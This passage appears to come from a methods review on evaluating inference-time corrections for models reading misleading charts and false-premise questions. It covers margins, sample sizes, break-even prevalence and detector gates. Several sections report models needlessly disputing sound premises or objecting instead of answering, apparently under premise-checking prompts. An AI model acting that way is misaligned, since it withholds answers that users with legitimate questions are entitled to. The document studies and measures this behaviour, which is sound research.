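Nam's and Tango's methods also need a result for every item both with and without the correction. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe ways to use incomplete pairs, but these assume that whether a result is missing does not depend on what it would have been. That assumption is doubtful when a table extractor crashes on complicated charts. If users would get no answer when this happens, the evaluator should count the item as incorrect instead of dropping it.

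### Choosing a margin

The margin should be based on the cost of errors. Suppose a company's assistant answers 10,000 benign chart questions a month, and each additional wrong answer takes £10 of staff time to correct. If the company would pay at most £2,000 a month for protection against misleading charts, it can tolerate 200 additional errors, so the margin is 2 percentage points.

If each error cost £1,000 instead, the margin would be 0.02 points. If 10% of test items were discordant, the test would need about 20 million items to verify that accuracy had fallen by less than this margin. It would then be better not to apply the correction to inputs where errors are so expensive.

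The same loss of accuracy also increases errors by a larger proportion when the baseline is higher. A 5-point loss from 57% accuracy means about 12% more errors, but from 95% it doubles them. Small losses can also add up. If a team makes five changes and tests each against the previous version with a 2-point margin, the system could lose almost 10 points in total without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original baseline prevents this.

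*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, advises basing the margin on a substantive criterion, such as a service agreement or a known noise level, rather than a round number. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) gave three reasons for its margin before computing any results. The margin was smaller than any difference likely to matter, about a tenth of the effect that motivated the study, and close to the variation between repeated runs. The first reason is the strongest, because a difference can be hard to distinguish from variation between runs and still do harm.

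An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always choose one that the correction passes. With a lower limit of −11.9 points, a margin of 12 would be enough. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, disclosed that a reviewer had suggested its 7-point margin after the main results were known, and reported the analysis as exploratory.

If nobody set a margin in advance, the evaluator can report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for its own equivalence tests. For InternVL2.5-8B with redrawing, that margin would be just over 11.9 points on the assumed counts. Readers can then decide whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

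Researchers seem to rarely set a margin for acceptable accuracy loss in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored with fewer bits) performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance, and none came with item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on. These claims concern compression rather than inference-time correction, but they also require showing that a change has not lowered accuracy.

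### How many benign items a test needs

If the correction has no true effect on benign accuracy, the number of items for 80% power at the one-sided 0.025 level is approximately

n = 7.85 × d / m²

The table gives some results.

| Margin | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 16% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,930 | 7,850 | 12,600 |
| 2 points | 981 | 1,960 | 3,140 |
| 3 points | 436 | 872 | 1,400 |
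| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 502 |

With 124 items and 16% discordant, as in the worked example, the smallest margin the test can use with adequate power is about 10 points. A harmless correction would have only a 28% chance of passing the test with a 5-point margin.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items required. A true loss in accuracy also increases the number, because m in the formula becomes the margin minus the loss. With 10% discordant items and a 2-point margin, a true loss of 1 point raises the number from about 1,960 to about 7,850, while a true gain of 1 point lowers it to about 870.

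The discordant share can never be much lower than the share of answers that change between identical runs. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice at temperature zero, 1.3% of 25,282 results changed between right and wrong. At that rate, even if a correction did nothing, the test would need about 1,020 benign items to show that accuracy had fallen by less than 1 point.

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models and used their discordant shares to calculate sample sizes. Harder tests didn't necessarily need more items. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, needed 2,164 items for a 2-point margin because a typical compressed model had 14% discordant items. GPQA, a much harder science test, needed 749 because the typical share was 4.8%.

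Singh's sample sizes use the one-sided 0.05 level, and at 0.025 the MMLU figure would be about 2,750. Singh says they give 80% power for equivalence, but the formula is for non-inferiority. Equivalence requires the confidence interval to lie between both limits, and these sample sizes give only about 60% power for that when the true difference is zero.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by removing items whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and removed items that it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the items whose results changed under a heavy form of compression.

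That shortcut is risky when testing a correction for harm. Compression disturbs a model in many small ways, but a correction may break answers the baseline always gets right, and the shortcut removes those items. The same margin would also allow fewer lost answers on the shorter test, because a net loss of 20 answers is twice as many percentage points if only half the items remain.

### Requiring a gain and no serious loss

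A correction should pass two tests before anyone claims that it helps without harming:

- The 95% interval for Δm lies entirely above zero.
- The 95% interval for Δb lies entirely above −m.

In the earlier invented example, with 100 items of each kind, the interval for the gain on misleading items lies well above zero. On the benign items, the correction fixed 2 answers and broke 8 (p = 0.058). The interval for the benign change runs from −12.1 to +0.1 points, so the correction fails the test with a 5-point margin. Under the usual practice, a researcher could truthfully report the same results as a significant gain and no significant loss.

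The evaluator doesn't need to adjust for running two tests, because both must succeed. If the correction produces no gain on misleading items, the first test has at most a 2.5% chance of showing one, and requiring the second test to succeed as well can't raise the chance of a false claim. The same reasoning applies if the gain is real but the benign loss exceeds the margin. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test.

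An evaluator who tries several corrections and reports whichever ones pass still needs to adjust for multiple comparisons. They can apply Holm's procedure, using the larger of the two one-sided p-values for each correction.

Requiring both tests to succeed makes it easier to miss a good correction. If each test has 80% power and the two sets of items are independent, the chance of passing both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Giving each test 90% power raises that chance to 81%, but takes about 34% more items. With a 5-point margin and 10% discordant items, the benign set grows from 314 to about 420. Matched twins are not independent, but two tests with 90% power each will still both succeed at least 80% of the time.

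### The parallel with diagnostic tests

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an old one. A test that is positive for everyone will detect every case, so a study needs results from healthy people too. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* treats both as main outcomes and combines them in an intersection-union test. A study can aim for superiority on one and non-inferiority on the other, just as a correction should be superior on misleading inputs and non-inferior on benign ones.

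Its example compares two ways of detecting pancreatic cancer with scans. For 90% power on both sensitivity and specificity, the study needs 74 people with cancer and 47 without. Researchers don't know who has cancer when they recruit patients, but they expect 47% to have it, so they must recruit 157 people to find 74 with cancer. About 83 of those recruited won't have cancer, which is far more than the study needs. The paper instead plans for less power on sensitivity and more on specificity, which keeps the product of the two powers at 80% and reduces the total number of patients.

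Evaluators who build their own test items can choose the numbers of misleading and benign items separately. Those who sample real user inputs have the same difficulty as the medical researchers, usually with a worse imbalance. If 5% of inputs are misleading, finding 100 misleading items means checking about 2,000 inputs. The other 1,900 can serve as the benign set, which is almost enough for a 2-point margin if 10% of the items are discordant. The gain on misleading inputs is then harder to prove than the absence of a loss on benign ones.

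### Harm to one kind of input

A correction can pass the benign test and still be very harmful for some users. This could happen if the correction's table extractor can't read treemaps, and only 50 of the 1,000 charts in the benign set are treemaps.

| Benign items | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 treemaps | 0 | 20 | −40.0 points | −53.6 to −26.4 |
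| 950 other charts | 30 | 30 | 0.0 points | −1.6 to +1.6 |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 50 | −2.0 points | −3.7 to −0.3 |

The whole set passes a 5-point margin. Someone who works mainly with treemaps would lose 40 points of accuracy.

Kübler and colleagues developed a test for this kind of concentrated loss. For each task, they divide B − F by √(F + B) and keep the largest result. They then simulate what the largest result would be if every change were a fair coin toss, which accounts for having picked the worst task. They applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B after compressing its weights to 8 bits. Accuracy over all six tasks fell by only 0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.21, but the worst-task test gave a p-value of 0.014. This was one of 17 model variants, so the result may be chance, but it suggests a possible loss that is not visible in the overall figure.

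A non-significant result on the worst task wouldn't prove that every task is safe. Proving that would require the correction to pass a non-inferiority test on each kind of input. With ten chart types, a 5-point margin and 10% discordant items, that takes 314 items per type, or 3,140 in all. Even then, a harmless correction would have an 80% chance of passing each test but only about an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

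A more practical plan is to set a strict margin for the whole benign set and a wider one for a few kinds of input where harm is most likely. At the same discordant share, a 10-point margin needs about 79 items of each kind. The evaluator should choose these kinds in advance, based on what is known about the correction. For corrections that extract tables, Tonglet and colleagues single out maps and scatter plots with many elements as hard to read. Benign charts that look misleading, such as rankings with first place at the top, are also good candidates.

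The chart study's benign set is too small for such checks. Only 8 of its 124 questions ask for items in order, so a single changed answer changes accuracy on them by 12.5 percentage points. Listing which answers the correction fixed and which it broke for each chart and question type would reveal a cluster of failures, even where there are too few questions to prove that a type is safe.

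## Deciding whether the gain is worth the loss

Some corrections improve results on misleading inputs but worsen them on benign ones. Whether to use such a correction depends on how often misleading inputs occur and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Net effect and break-even prevalence

Prevalence, π, is the share of inputs in actual use that are misleading. A correction changes accuracy by Δm on that share and by Δb on the rest, so its effect on overall accuracy is

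net effect = πΔm + (1 − π)Δb

As π rises from 0 to 1, the net effect moves in a straight line from Δb to Δm. If Δb is negative and Δm is positive, the line crosses zero once. Setting the net effect to zero gives π(Δm − Δb) = −Δb, so the break-even prevalence is

π* = −Δb / (Δm − Δb)

Above π*, the correction increases the number of right answers, and below π* it reduces that number. The table applies both formulas to the two corrections that worked in the chart study, with all changes in percentage points.

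| Correction and model | Δm | Δb | Break-even | Net effect at 5% | Net effect at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based answering, Qwen2VL-7B | +19.6 | −7.3 | 27% | −5.9 | +6.2 |
| Table-based answering, Ovis1.6-9B | +15.4 | −8.9 | 37% | −7.7 | +3.3 |
| Table-based answering, InternVL2.5-8B | +20.3 | −4.8 | 19% | −3.6 | +7.7 |
| Redrawing, Qwen2VL-7B | +9.8 | −2.4 | 20% | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| Redrawing, Ovis1.6-9B | +14.7 | −3.2 | 18% | −2.3 | +5.7 |
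| Redrawing, InternVL2.5-8B | +2.1 | −4.8 | 70% | −4.5 | −1.4 |

Five of the six combinations improve accuracy when 50% of inputs are misleading, but all six reduce it when 5% are. A pooled average over the chart study's items would hide this, because 143 of the 267 (54%) are misleading.

The formula for π* is only useful when Δm and Δb have opposite signs. Table-based answering improved ChartGemma's accuracy on both kinds of chart, so it helps that model at any prevalence. It lowered GPT5-mini's accuracy on both, so it never helps that model, and the formula gives a meaningless break-even of 183%. Redrawing gave GPT5-mini a small gain and a small loss, which put the break-even at about 53%.

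Mahbub and colleagues' Deception Score combines errors on misleading and benign charts in one number, so we can't use it to calculate a break-even point.

### How uncertain the break-even is

The break-even combines two estimates, and small errors in either can move it a long way. If the misleading and benign items are independent, and SEm and SEb are the standard errors of the two changes, a 95% interval for the net effect is

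πΔm + (1 − π)Δb ± 1.96 × √(π²SEm² + (1 − π)²SEb²)

The range for the break-even consists of every prevalence at which this interval includes zero.

Suppose table-based answering with Qwen2VL-7B fixed 36 answers and broke 8 on misleading charts, and fixed 6 and broke 15 on benign ones. The standard errors of the net change in accuracy would be 4.3 points on misleading charts and 3.6 on benign ones, and the break-even prevalence of misleading charts could be anywhere from about 1% to 48%. The interval for the net effect would run from +0.6 to +11.7 points at 50% prevalence, and from −12.7 to +0.9 at 5%.

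When the benign loss isn't significant, the range for the break-even starts at zero, because the correction may do no harm. If the gain isn't significant either, as with redrawing for InternVL2.5-8B, the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the 70% in the table means very little.

At low prevalence, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the benign items. In the example, increasing their number from 124 to 1,000 would narrow the interval at 5% prevalence to between −8.3 and −3.5 points, if the rates of fixing and breaking stayed the same. Adding more misleading items would barely change the interval.

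Matched twins aren't independent, so a 95% confidence interval for the net effect has to account for the pairing. The evaluator can repeatedly draw whole pairs at random, with replacement, and recalculate the net effect each time. The middle 95% of the results gives that interval.

### Estimating prevalence

The most direct way to estimate prevalence is to have people label a random sample of real inputs. If 20 out of 400 are misleading, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. For table-based answering, that is precise enough to decide whether to use the correction if the break-even is really 27%, but not if it could be as low as 1%.

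The labellers need to see each question together with its chart, because a distortion that doesn't affect the question does no harm. Counting misleading charts without looking at the questions would overestimate how common harmful distortions are.

A detector can examine far more inputs than people can, but its errors affect the estimate. Let s be its detection rate, the share of misleading inputs it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of benign inputs it flags. If it flags a share a of all inputs, then

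π = (a − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a flag rate of 13.5% implies a prevalence of 5%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 12%, the prevalence is only 2.2%. A small error in f can therefore change the estimate a lot, and false-alarm rates can shift on new data. It's safer to have people label separate random samples of flagged and unflagged inputs, then weight each sample by the share of inputs it represents.

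Collections of misleading charts can't show how common such charts are. Tonglet and colleagues built Misviz, a set of 2,604 real charts, for their detection study, *Is this chart lying to me?* About 70% of the charts are misleading because the team took many of them from websites that collect bad ones.

Δm also depends on the mix of distortions, because it is an average over the misleading items in the test. Labels that don't match the sizes of bars or slices affect 32% of all charts in Misviz, but only 5% of the misleading items in the chart study. Inverted axes make up 18% of those items, but no more than 5% of Misviz charts have one. If a correction handles mismatched labels well and inverted axes badly, its gain in actual use could be larger than Δm. An evaluator who knows how common each distortion is in actual use can measure the gain for each one and weight it by that frequency.

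When the prevalence is unknown, the evaluator should report Δm, Δb, the break-even prevalence with its interval, and the net effect at several prevalences, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Users can then draw different conclusions depending on how often they see misleading charts. The prevalence may be well above the break-even for a fact-checker who receives suspicious charts all day, but it is probably far below it for an analyst who reads the company's own dashboards.

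### Unequal costs of errors

So far, every error has counted equally. If an error costs cm on a misleading input and cb on a benign one, the average saving per input is

πcmΔm + (1 − π)cbΔb

With w = cm / cb, the break-even becomes

π* = −Δb / (wΔm − Δb)

Suppose a newsroom uses Qwen2VL-7B to read charts. An ordinary error costs £10 to correct, but an error on a misleading chart costs £50, because editors are less likely to notice it before publication. Then w is 5, and the break-even for table-based answering falls from 27% to about 7%.

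At a prevalence of 5%, the correction would still lose money. Out of 1,000 questions, it would prevent about 10 errors on misleading charts, saving £490, and cause about 69 on benign charts, costing £690. For the correction to break even, an error on a misleading chart would have to cost about seven times as much as one on a benign chart.

Errors on misleading charts can also be less harmful than errors on benign ones. A truncated axis might make a model call a moderate difference large, while misreading a benign chart might produce a completely wrong figure. Users who can see the misleading chart may already have the false impression, so a wrong answer that repeats it adds little harm. If an error on a misleading chart does half as much harm as one on a benign chart, the break-even rises to 43%.

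These formulas give every error on a misleading chart the same weight, but only some of those errors repeat the false impression. In *Navigating the Mirage*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use "trap" for the answer that the distortion suggests, and they penalise it specifically when training a system to read misleading charts. An evaluator can likewise count trap answers separately from other errors.

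In the next invented example, a trap answer costs £50 and any other wrong answer costs £10.

| 100 misleading items | Right | Trap answer | Other wrong answer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 60 | 10 | £3,100 |
| With the correction | 50 | 30 | 20 | £1,700 |

The correction saves £14 per item. A flat cost of £50 for every error would put the saving at only £10, because it ignores the benefit of turning 10 trap answers into less harmful mistakes. The method used to get the £14 figure can also assign a separate cost to "cannot tell".

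### Applying the correction only to flagged inputs

If a correction has the same average effect on flagged and unflagged items of each kind, adding a gate changes the net effect to

πsΔm + (1 − π)fΔb

and the break-even is

π* = −fΔb / (sΔm − fΔb)

For Ovis1.6-9B with table-based answering, a gate that keeps 80% of the gain (s = 0.8) and 10% of the loss (f = 0.1) lowers the break-even from 37% to about 7%.

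Written as odds, the break-even is

π* / (1 − π*) = (f / s) × (−Δb / Δm)

A gate lowers the break-even point only if it flags misleading inputs at a higher rate than benign ones. A strict gate with a low detection rate can have a very low break-even point, but it will fix few answers.

At 5% prevalence, this gate changes Ovis1.6-9B's net effect from −7.7 points to −0.2. Even a perfect gate would give only +0.8 points, because the correction can help only on the 5% of inputs that are misleading. That limit is worth calculating before anyone spends months building a detector.

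Most flagged inputs can still be benign. If 5% of 1,000 charts are misleading, the gate would flag 40 of the 50 misleading charts and 95 of the 950 benign ones, so about 70% of the charts that receive the correction don't need it.

The assumption of equal effects fails when the same features influence both the detector and the correction. For example, benign charts with many lines or unusual axes may both trigger false alarms and be hard to turn into tables. If table-based answering lost 30 points on the flagged benign charts instead of 8.9, Ovis1.6-9B's gated break-even would be about 20% rather than 7%.

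In the worst case, the gate would prevent none of the loss. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 12 of the chart study's 124 benign charts, and Ovis1.6-9B's net loss of 11 answers could fall entirely on those charts.

The gain can also shrink if the same model detects distortions and answers questions, because it may mainly flag the distortions it can already handle and miss the ones that deceive it. The evaluator can avoid relying on the assumption by running the complete gated system on every misleading and benign item. The two changes in accuracy then include the detector's errors, so the first net-effect formula applies directly.

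### How well detectors recognise misleading charts

Tonglet and colleagues proposed gating in the chart study. They argued that a highly accurate detector would remove any risk to benign charts and allow a different correction for each distortion. Current detectors don't seem accurate enough for either purpose.

In their detection study, Tonglet and colleagues tested detectors on Misviz, which covers 12 kinds of distortion. They report precision, the share of flagged charts that are misleading, rather than the false-alarm rate, but the false-alarm rate can be calculated from their figures. In every 100 Misviz charts, about 69 are misleading and 31 are benign. GPT-4.1 flags 94.3% of the misleading ones, or about 65. Its precision is 84.5%, so it flags about 77 charts in total, including about 12 of the 31 benign ones. Its false-alarm rate is therefore about 39%.

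The next table gives the calculated false-alarm rate for five detectors. The last column gives what Ovis1.6-9B's break-even with table-based answering would be with each detector as the gate, assuming the detector performs as it did on Misviz and, as before, that effects are equal on flagged and unflagged items. Without a gate, the break-even is 37%.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Gated break-even |
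|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90% | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87% | 59% | 28% |
| Classifier trained on synthetic charts | 92% | 70% | 30% |
| Rule-based checker | 20% | 27% | 43% |

The rule-based checker uses a separate model to extract the axes, then checks them against rules, such as that a numerical axis should start at zero. It flags real benign charts more often than real misleading ones, so using it as a gate would be worse than using no gate. The extraction model was trained on synthetic charts, and Tonglet and colleagues found it didn't generalise well to real ones.

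Even with o3, the best gate in the table, Ovis1.6-9B would lose about 1.9 points overall if 5% of charts were misleading. To break even at that rate, a gate that detects 90% of misleading charts could flag no more than about 8% of benign ones.

GPT-4.1's mistakes suggest ways to reduce false alarms. In a sample of 30 wrong predictions, 14 came from misapplying a definition. For example, it sometimes reported a dual axis just because a chart had several lines, or called a pie chart inappropriate because its values didn't add up to 100, even though they were counts rather than percentages. Another 10 came from misjudging the sizes of bars or slices.

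Choosing a correction for each distortion is harder still, because the detector also has to identify the distortion. GPT-4.1 identified the exact set of distortions in 54% of misleading charts, and o3 in 59%.

Das and Mueller report better detection, with an F1 score of 0.96 for their tool MisVisFix at finding problems in charts. F1 combines precision with the detection rate and doesn't count the benign charts that the detector correctly leaves alone. Their test set is 80% misleading, so a detector that called every chart misleading would score 0.89 at classifying charts as misleading or benign. The 0.96 may reflect good detection, but it doesn't provide the false-alarm rate needed to evaluate a gate.

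In *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, Lo and Qu (2024) tried nine prompts on four models. Accuracy fell as they expanded the prompts from five kinds of chart problem to 21. A gate may therefore work better if it checks only for distortions that the correction can fix.

Newer models still report many problems that aren't there. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) asked three models to list every misleading element in 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, which the researchers made by removing the misleading elements from the originals' code.

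| Model | False elements on corrected charts | Average per corrected chart | Average per misleading chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 418 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini-3 | 625 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The models named roughly as many false elements on a corrected chart as on a misleading one. These averages don't give a false-alarm rate, because one chart can have several false elements. Claude-4.5's 250 false elements could come from 250 of the 285 charts or from far fewer.

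Across the three models, the most common false report was that a chart was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion. Such reports needn't trigger a correction for distorted axes, and excluding them would make the gate more selective without changing the detector.

### Comparing several corrections

An evaluator comparing several corrections can plot each one with Δb on the horizontal axis and Δm on the vertical axis, and the baseline at the origin. The evaluator can then drop a correction if another is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one.

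The table gives the points for Qwen2VL-7B and the number of model calls per question. It leaves out the warning, which relied on the dataset's labels.

| Correction | Δb | Δm | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Axes added | 0.0 | −0.7 | 2 |
| Table added | +1.6 | +5.6 | 2 |
| Table and axes added | −0.8 | +5.6 | 3 |
| Table-based answering | −7.3 | +19.6 | 2 |
| Redrawing | −2.4 | +9.8 | 3 |

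On accuracy alone, adding the table beats the baseline and both versions that include the axes. The choice between the three remaining candidates depends on π, the prevalence of misleading inputs. On the plot, all points with the same net effect lie on a line with a slope of −(1 − π)/π. At 10% prevalence the slope is −9, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on benign inputs offsets a gain of nine on misleading ones.

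By this measure, adding the table is the best choice up to a prevalence of about 39%, and table-based answering is best above that. Redrawing becomes better than adding the table only at about 49%, where table-based answering is already better than both. So a correction can pass the first comparison and still not be the best choice at any prevalence.

These rankings depend on a few answers. Adding the table gained two correct answers on benign items and eight on misleading ones, and neither gain was significant. If the table's true effect is zero, redrawing is the best choice when the prevalence of misleading inputs is between about 20% and 33%. Error bars on the plot show such near-ties, and McNemar's test can compare two corrections on the same items. It's safest to keep a candidate if its disadvantage is small and uncertain.

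A gate adds another point to the plot. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, gating table-based answering for Qwen2VL-7B cuts the loss on benign inputs from 7.3 to about 0.7 and lowers the gain on misleading inputs from 19.6 to about 15.7. The gated version beats ungated redrawing on both axes. Plotting the gated system at several detector thresholds shows how much of the gain is lost with each reduction in harm.

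Zhang and colleagues report that their ChartCynics system improves accuracy on ordinary charts as well as misleading ones. It compares a visual inspection of the chart with the text and numbers extracted from it. If both improvements hold up against the same model without the system, it would be worthwhile however common misleading charts are, leaving aside the extra computation. But the full system includes additional training, so its results don't come from an inference-time correction alone.

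When compute matters, a correction should be dropped only if another does at least as well on both misleading and benign inputs and uses no more compute. For Qwen2VL-7B, this brings the baseline back into the comparison, because it needs only one call. The number of calls is a rough measure of compute, since a call to a small text-only model uses less than one that processes an image, and redrawing also has to run the generated code.

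The cost of each additional right answer is the extra cost per question divided by the net effect. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, the experiments cost $1,169 with GPT-5.2 and $194 with Gemini-3, or about 8 cents and 1.3 cents per trial. If the gate for Qwen2VL-7B cost the same per chart and had a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the gated system would give about nine more right answers per 1,000 questions at 10% prevalence. Detection alone would cost about $8.80 per additional right answer at GPT-5.2's price and $1.50 at Gemini-3's.

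The evaluator should report the median latency and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of answers arrive. An average isn't enough because a gate makes answers to flagged questions take much longer than the rest. Running the detector and the baseline at the same time can avoid much of the delay on unflagged questions. If users can't wait longer than a fixed time, the evaluator should remove any correction that regularly exceeds it before comparing the others.

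## What tests on both kinds of input have found for text

Four kinds of text often mislead language models: a false statement in the user's question, a retrieved passage with an error, a user's objection to a right answer, and an attacker's instruction hidden in a document. Each has a benign counterpart that looks much the same, such as a true statement or a justified objection. Researchers have proposed corrections for all four, but many of their tests leave out the benign counterpart or replace it with something easier.

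### False statements in questions

The simplest correction is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model that the user may be wrong and that it should point out and fix any mistakes. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on 400 maths problems, each with a wrong equation added and presented as the user's first thoughts. One problem asks for the depth of a canal whose cross-section is a trapezium 14 m wide at the top and 8 m wide at the bottom, with an area of 550 m². The user suggests that the area is the difference between the widths times the depth, which gives a depth of about 92 m. Using the average width instead gives the correct depth of 50 m.

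They scored each model only on problems it had solved in an earlier run without the equation. They then reran those problems with and without the equation, so the baseline isn't automatically 100%.

Even with the instruction, the eight standard models' accuracy was 10.02% to 72.20% lower, in relative terms, than on the original problems. Mixtral 8×7B had the largest drop, from 76.9% to 21.4%.

Most of that damage comes from the wrong equation rather than the instruction. Adding the instruction to the same misleading problems raised accuracy for five of the eight models and lowered it for three. Llama-3.2-90B gained 12.4 points, while the 1B version lost 13.9. The 1B model corrected the user in 51.5% of cases, up from 2.25%, but almost all of its corrections were wrong. Among four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 33.6% to 77.1%, and only the smallest got worse.

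Feng and colleagues also report that the instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the original problems from 98.0% to 96.1%, while raising it on the misleading ones from 85.6% to 88.2%. The break-even prevalence is therefore about 43%, but both changes are small, and a paired test would be needed to tell them from chance. The model had already solved the original problems once, so its accuracy on them could fall but had almost no room to rise.

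The original problems are also too easy a test of harm. They contain no equation from the user, so an instruction to correct the user has little to act on. A matched benign input would include a correct equation, and the test would count how often the model rejects it. Feng and colleagues could have built such inputs, since they made each wrong equation by altering a correct one. They also mention cases where a model should accept a normally false statement, such as 7 + 1 = 10 in a problem about octal numbers.

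### Checking each claim separately

A more elaborate correction is DEDUCE, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, designed for questions with one or more factual errors. It comes in a fine-tuned version and a version that only uses prompts, which is the one that counts as an inference-time correction. The prompted version works as follows:

1. The model splits the question into separate factual claims, checks whether each is true, and checks whether any two contradict each other. It then summarises the errors.
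2. The model drafts a plan for answering. In a second role, it reviews the plan for missed errors and for corrections of things that were right. If the two roles disagree, a third one settles the final plan.
3. The model follows the plan, explaining the error before it answers the question.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on MisFactQA, the researchers' own set of questions with factual errors. The middle column shows results for a less demanding alternative that only adds a few worked examples to the prompt.

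| Model | Baseline | Worked examples | DEDUCE, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 | 49.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 24.2 | 36.2 | 57.8 |

DEDUCE did best on all three models, but for Llama the examples alone produced 34 of the 40 points. DEDUCE also calls the model several times per question. Wang and colleagues report token counts only for the fine-tuned version, so there is still no comparison at equal computation for the prompted version.

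Every question in MisFactQA contains an error. FalseQA, a second test set, has 213 questions with true premises and 687 with false ones, but the main results don't score the two groups separately. Two of the paper's three new measures, the misleading rate and the correction rate, are defined only for questions with errors. If the model wrongly marks a true claim as false in the first step, every later step will build on that mistake. Scoring the 213 true-premise questions separately could show how often this happens.

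Wang and colleagues report results on both misleading and benign questions for a much simpler correction, a hint that the question may contain factual errors. They built the true and false versions of the questions from the same background facts.

| Model | True premise, without and with the hint | False premise | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 63.8% | 11.6% → 43.0% | 19.3% → 49.7% |
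| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% → 77.2% | 12.3% → 12.2% | 23.0% → 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.4% → 81.7% | 6.2% → 22.6% | 43.7% → 65.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 59.5% → 59.1% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 8.8% → 7.8% |

The hint helped Llama a great deal but did not help Gemma. It seems to do almost no harm on true premises, where no model lost more than half a point. However, the paper counts a response as right if it contains the right answer, so a model that first disputes a true premise and then answers correctly would not lose any points.

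### When the model objects to everything

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, counted the objections themselves and got a much worse result. The pilot used real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators had marked which questions rest on a false assumption. The prompt told the model to point out any false assumption briefly instead of answering. Wagner fixed the hypotheses and design before running the pilot on 120 questions with false assumptions and 120 with sound ones.

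The table gives the percentage of questions whose premise the model disputed.

| Policy | Llama-3.1-8B, false | Llama-3.1-8B, sound | Qwen2.5-7B, false | Qwen2.5-7B, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Premise-checking prompt for all questions | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| The same prompt for a random 35% | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| The same prompt for the 35% a gate selects | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

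The prompt mainly made both models more likely to dispute any premise, whether false or sound. With the prompt, Qwen disputed 76% of false premises, up from 0%, but it disputed sound premises slightly more often. A test on false premises alone would have shown only the increase from 0% to 76%. For Llama, d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes false premises from sound ones, was only about 0.5.

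The gate is a small classifier that reads the model's activations before the model answers. It does much better than the random gate, which serves as a placebo, so using the prompt on fewer questions isn't enough to produce the gain. Wagner says the gate roughly triples the precision of Llama's objections, but on these figures the share of objections that are justified rises from 56% to 75%, and the ratio of justified to needless objections rises from 1.3 to 3.

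Those shares apply to a test in which half the questions contain a false premise, compared with about a quarter in the source collection. At the source collection's rate, if Llama received the prompt with each of 1,000 questions, it would make 185 justified objections and about 428 needless ones. With the gate, it would make about 105 of each.

An objection to a false premise can also be wrong in its details. An automatic comparison found that 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises matched the annotators' corrections, though it may have missed correct objections that were worded differently. If the same share holds with the gate, only about 56 of its 105 justified objections would match. The 105 people with sound questions would get an objection instead of an answer.

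The results of the two hint experiments probably differ for several reasons. Wang and colleagues used questions with definite facts, while the assumptions behind a forum question are often vague enough to dispute. Their prompt also mentioned possible errors without telling the model to object instead of answering. The scoring rule may matter as much as either of these differences. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of false premises in conversations about images, also records whether a response needlessly questions, corrects or rejects a true premise, a rule that would suit text as well.

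Without a correction, needless objections can be very rare. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises but refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. A correction could therefore prevent many made-up answers, but on answerable questions it has little room to lower the refusal rate and could raise it.

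### Models that know the correction but leave it out

A model may correct a false claim when someone asks about it directly, yet accept the same claim as part of a task. In an example from *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, and it corrected the date to 2012. When the request came from someone writing a literature review, who wanted formal prose and nothing beyond their outline, the model accepted 2008.

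Across eight models and 300 false claims, the models accepted 19% to 90% of the claims in a task after correcting the same claims when given them alone. The paper counts a claim as accepted if the model accepted it in any of up to ten versions of the task, so these are not rates for a single request. In a separate experiment with one combined task description, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the claims, compared with about 90% by the ten-version count.

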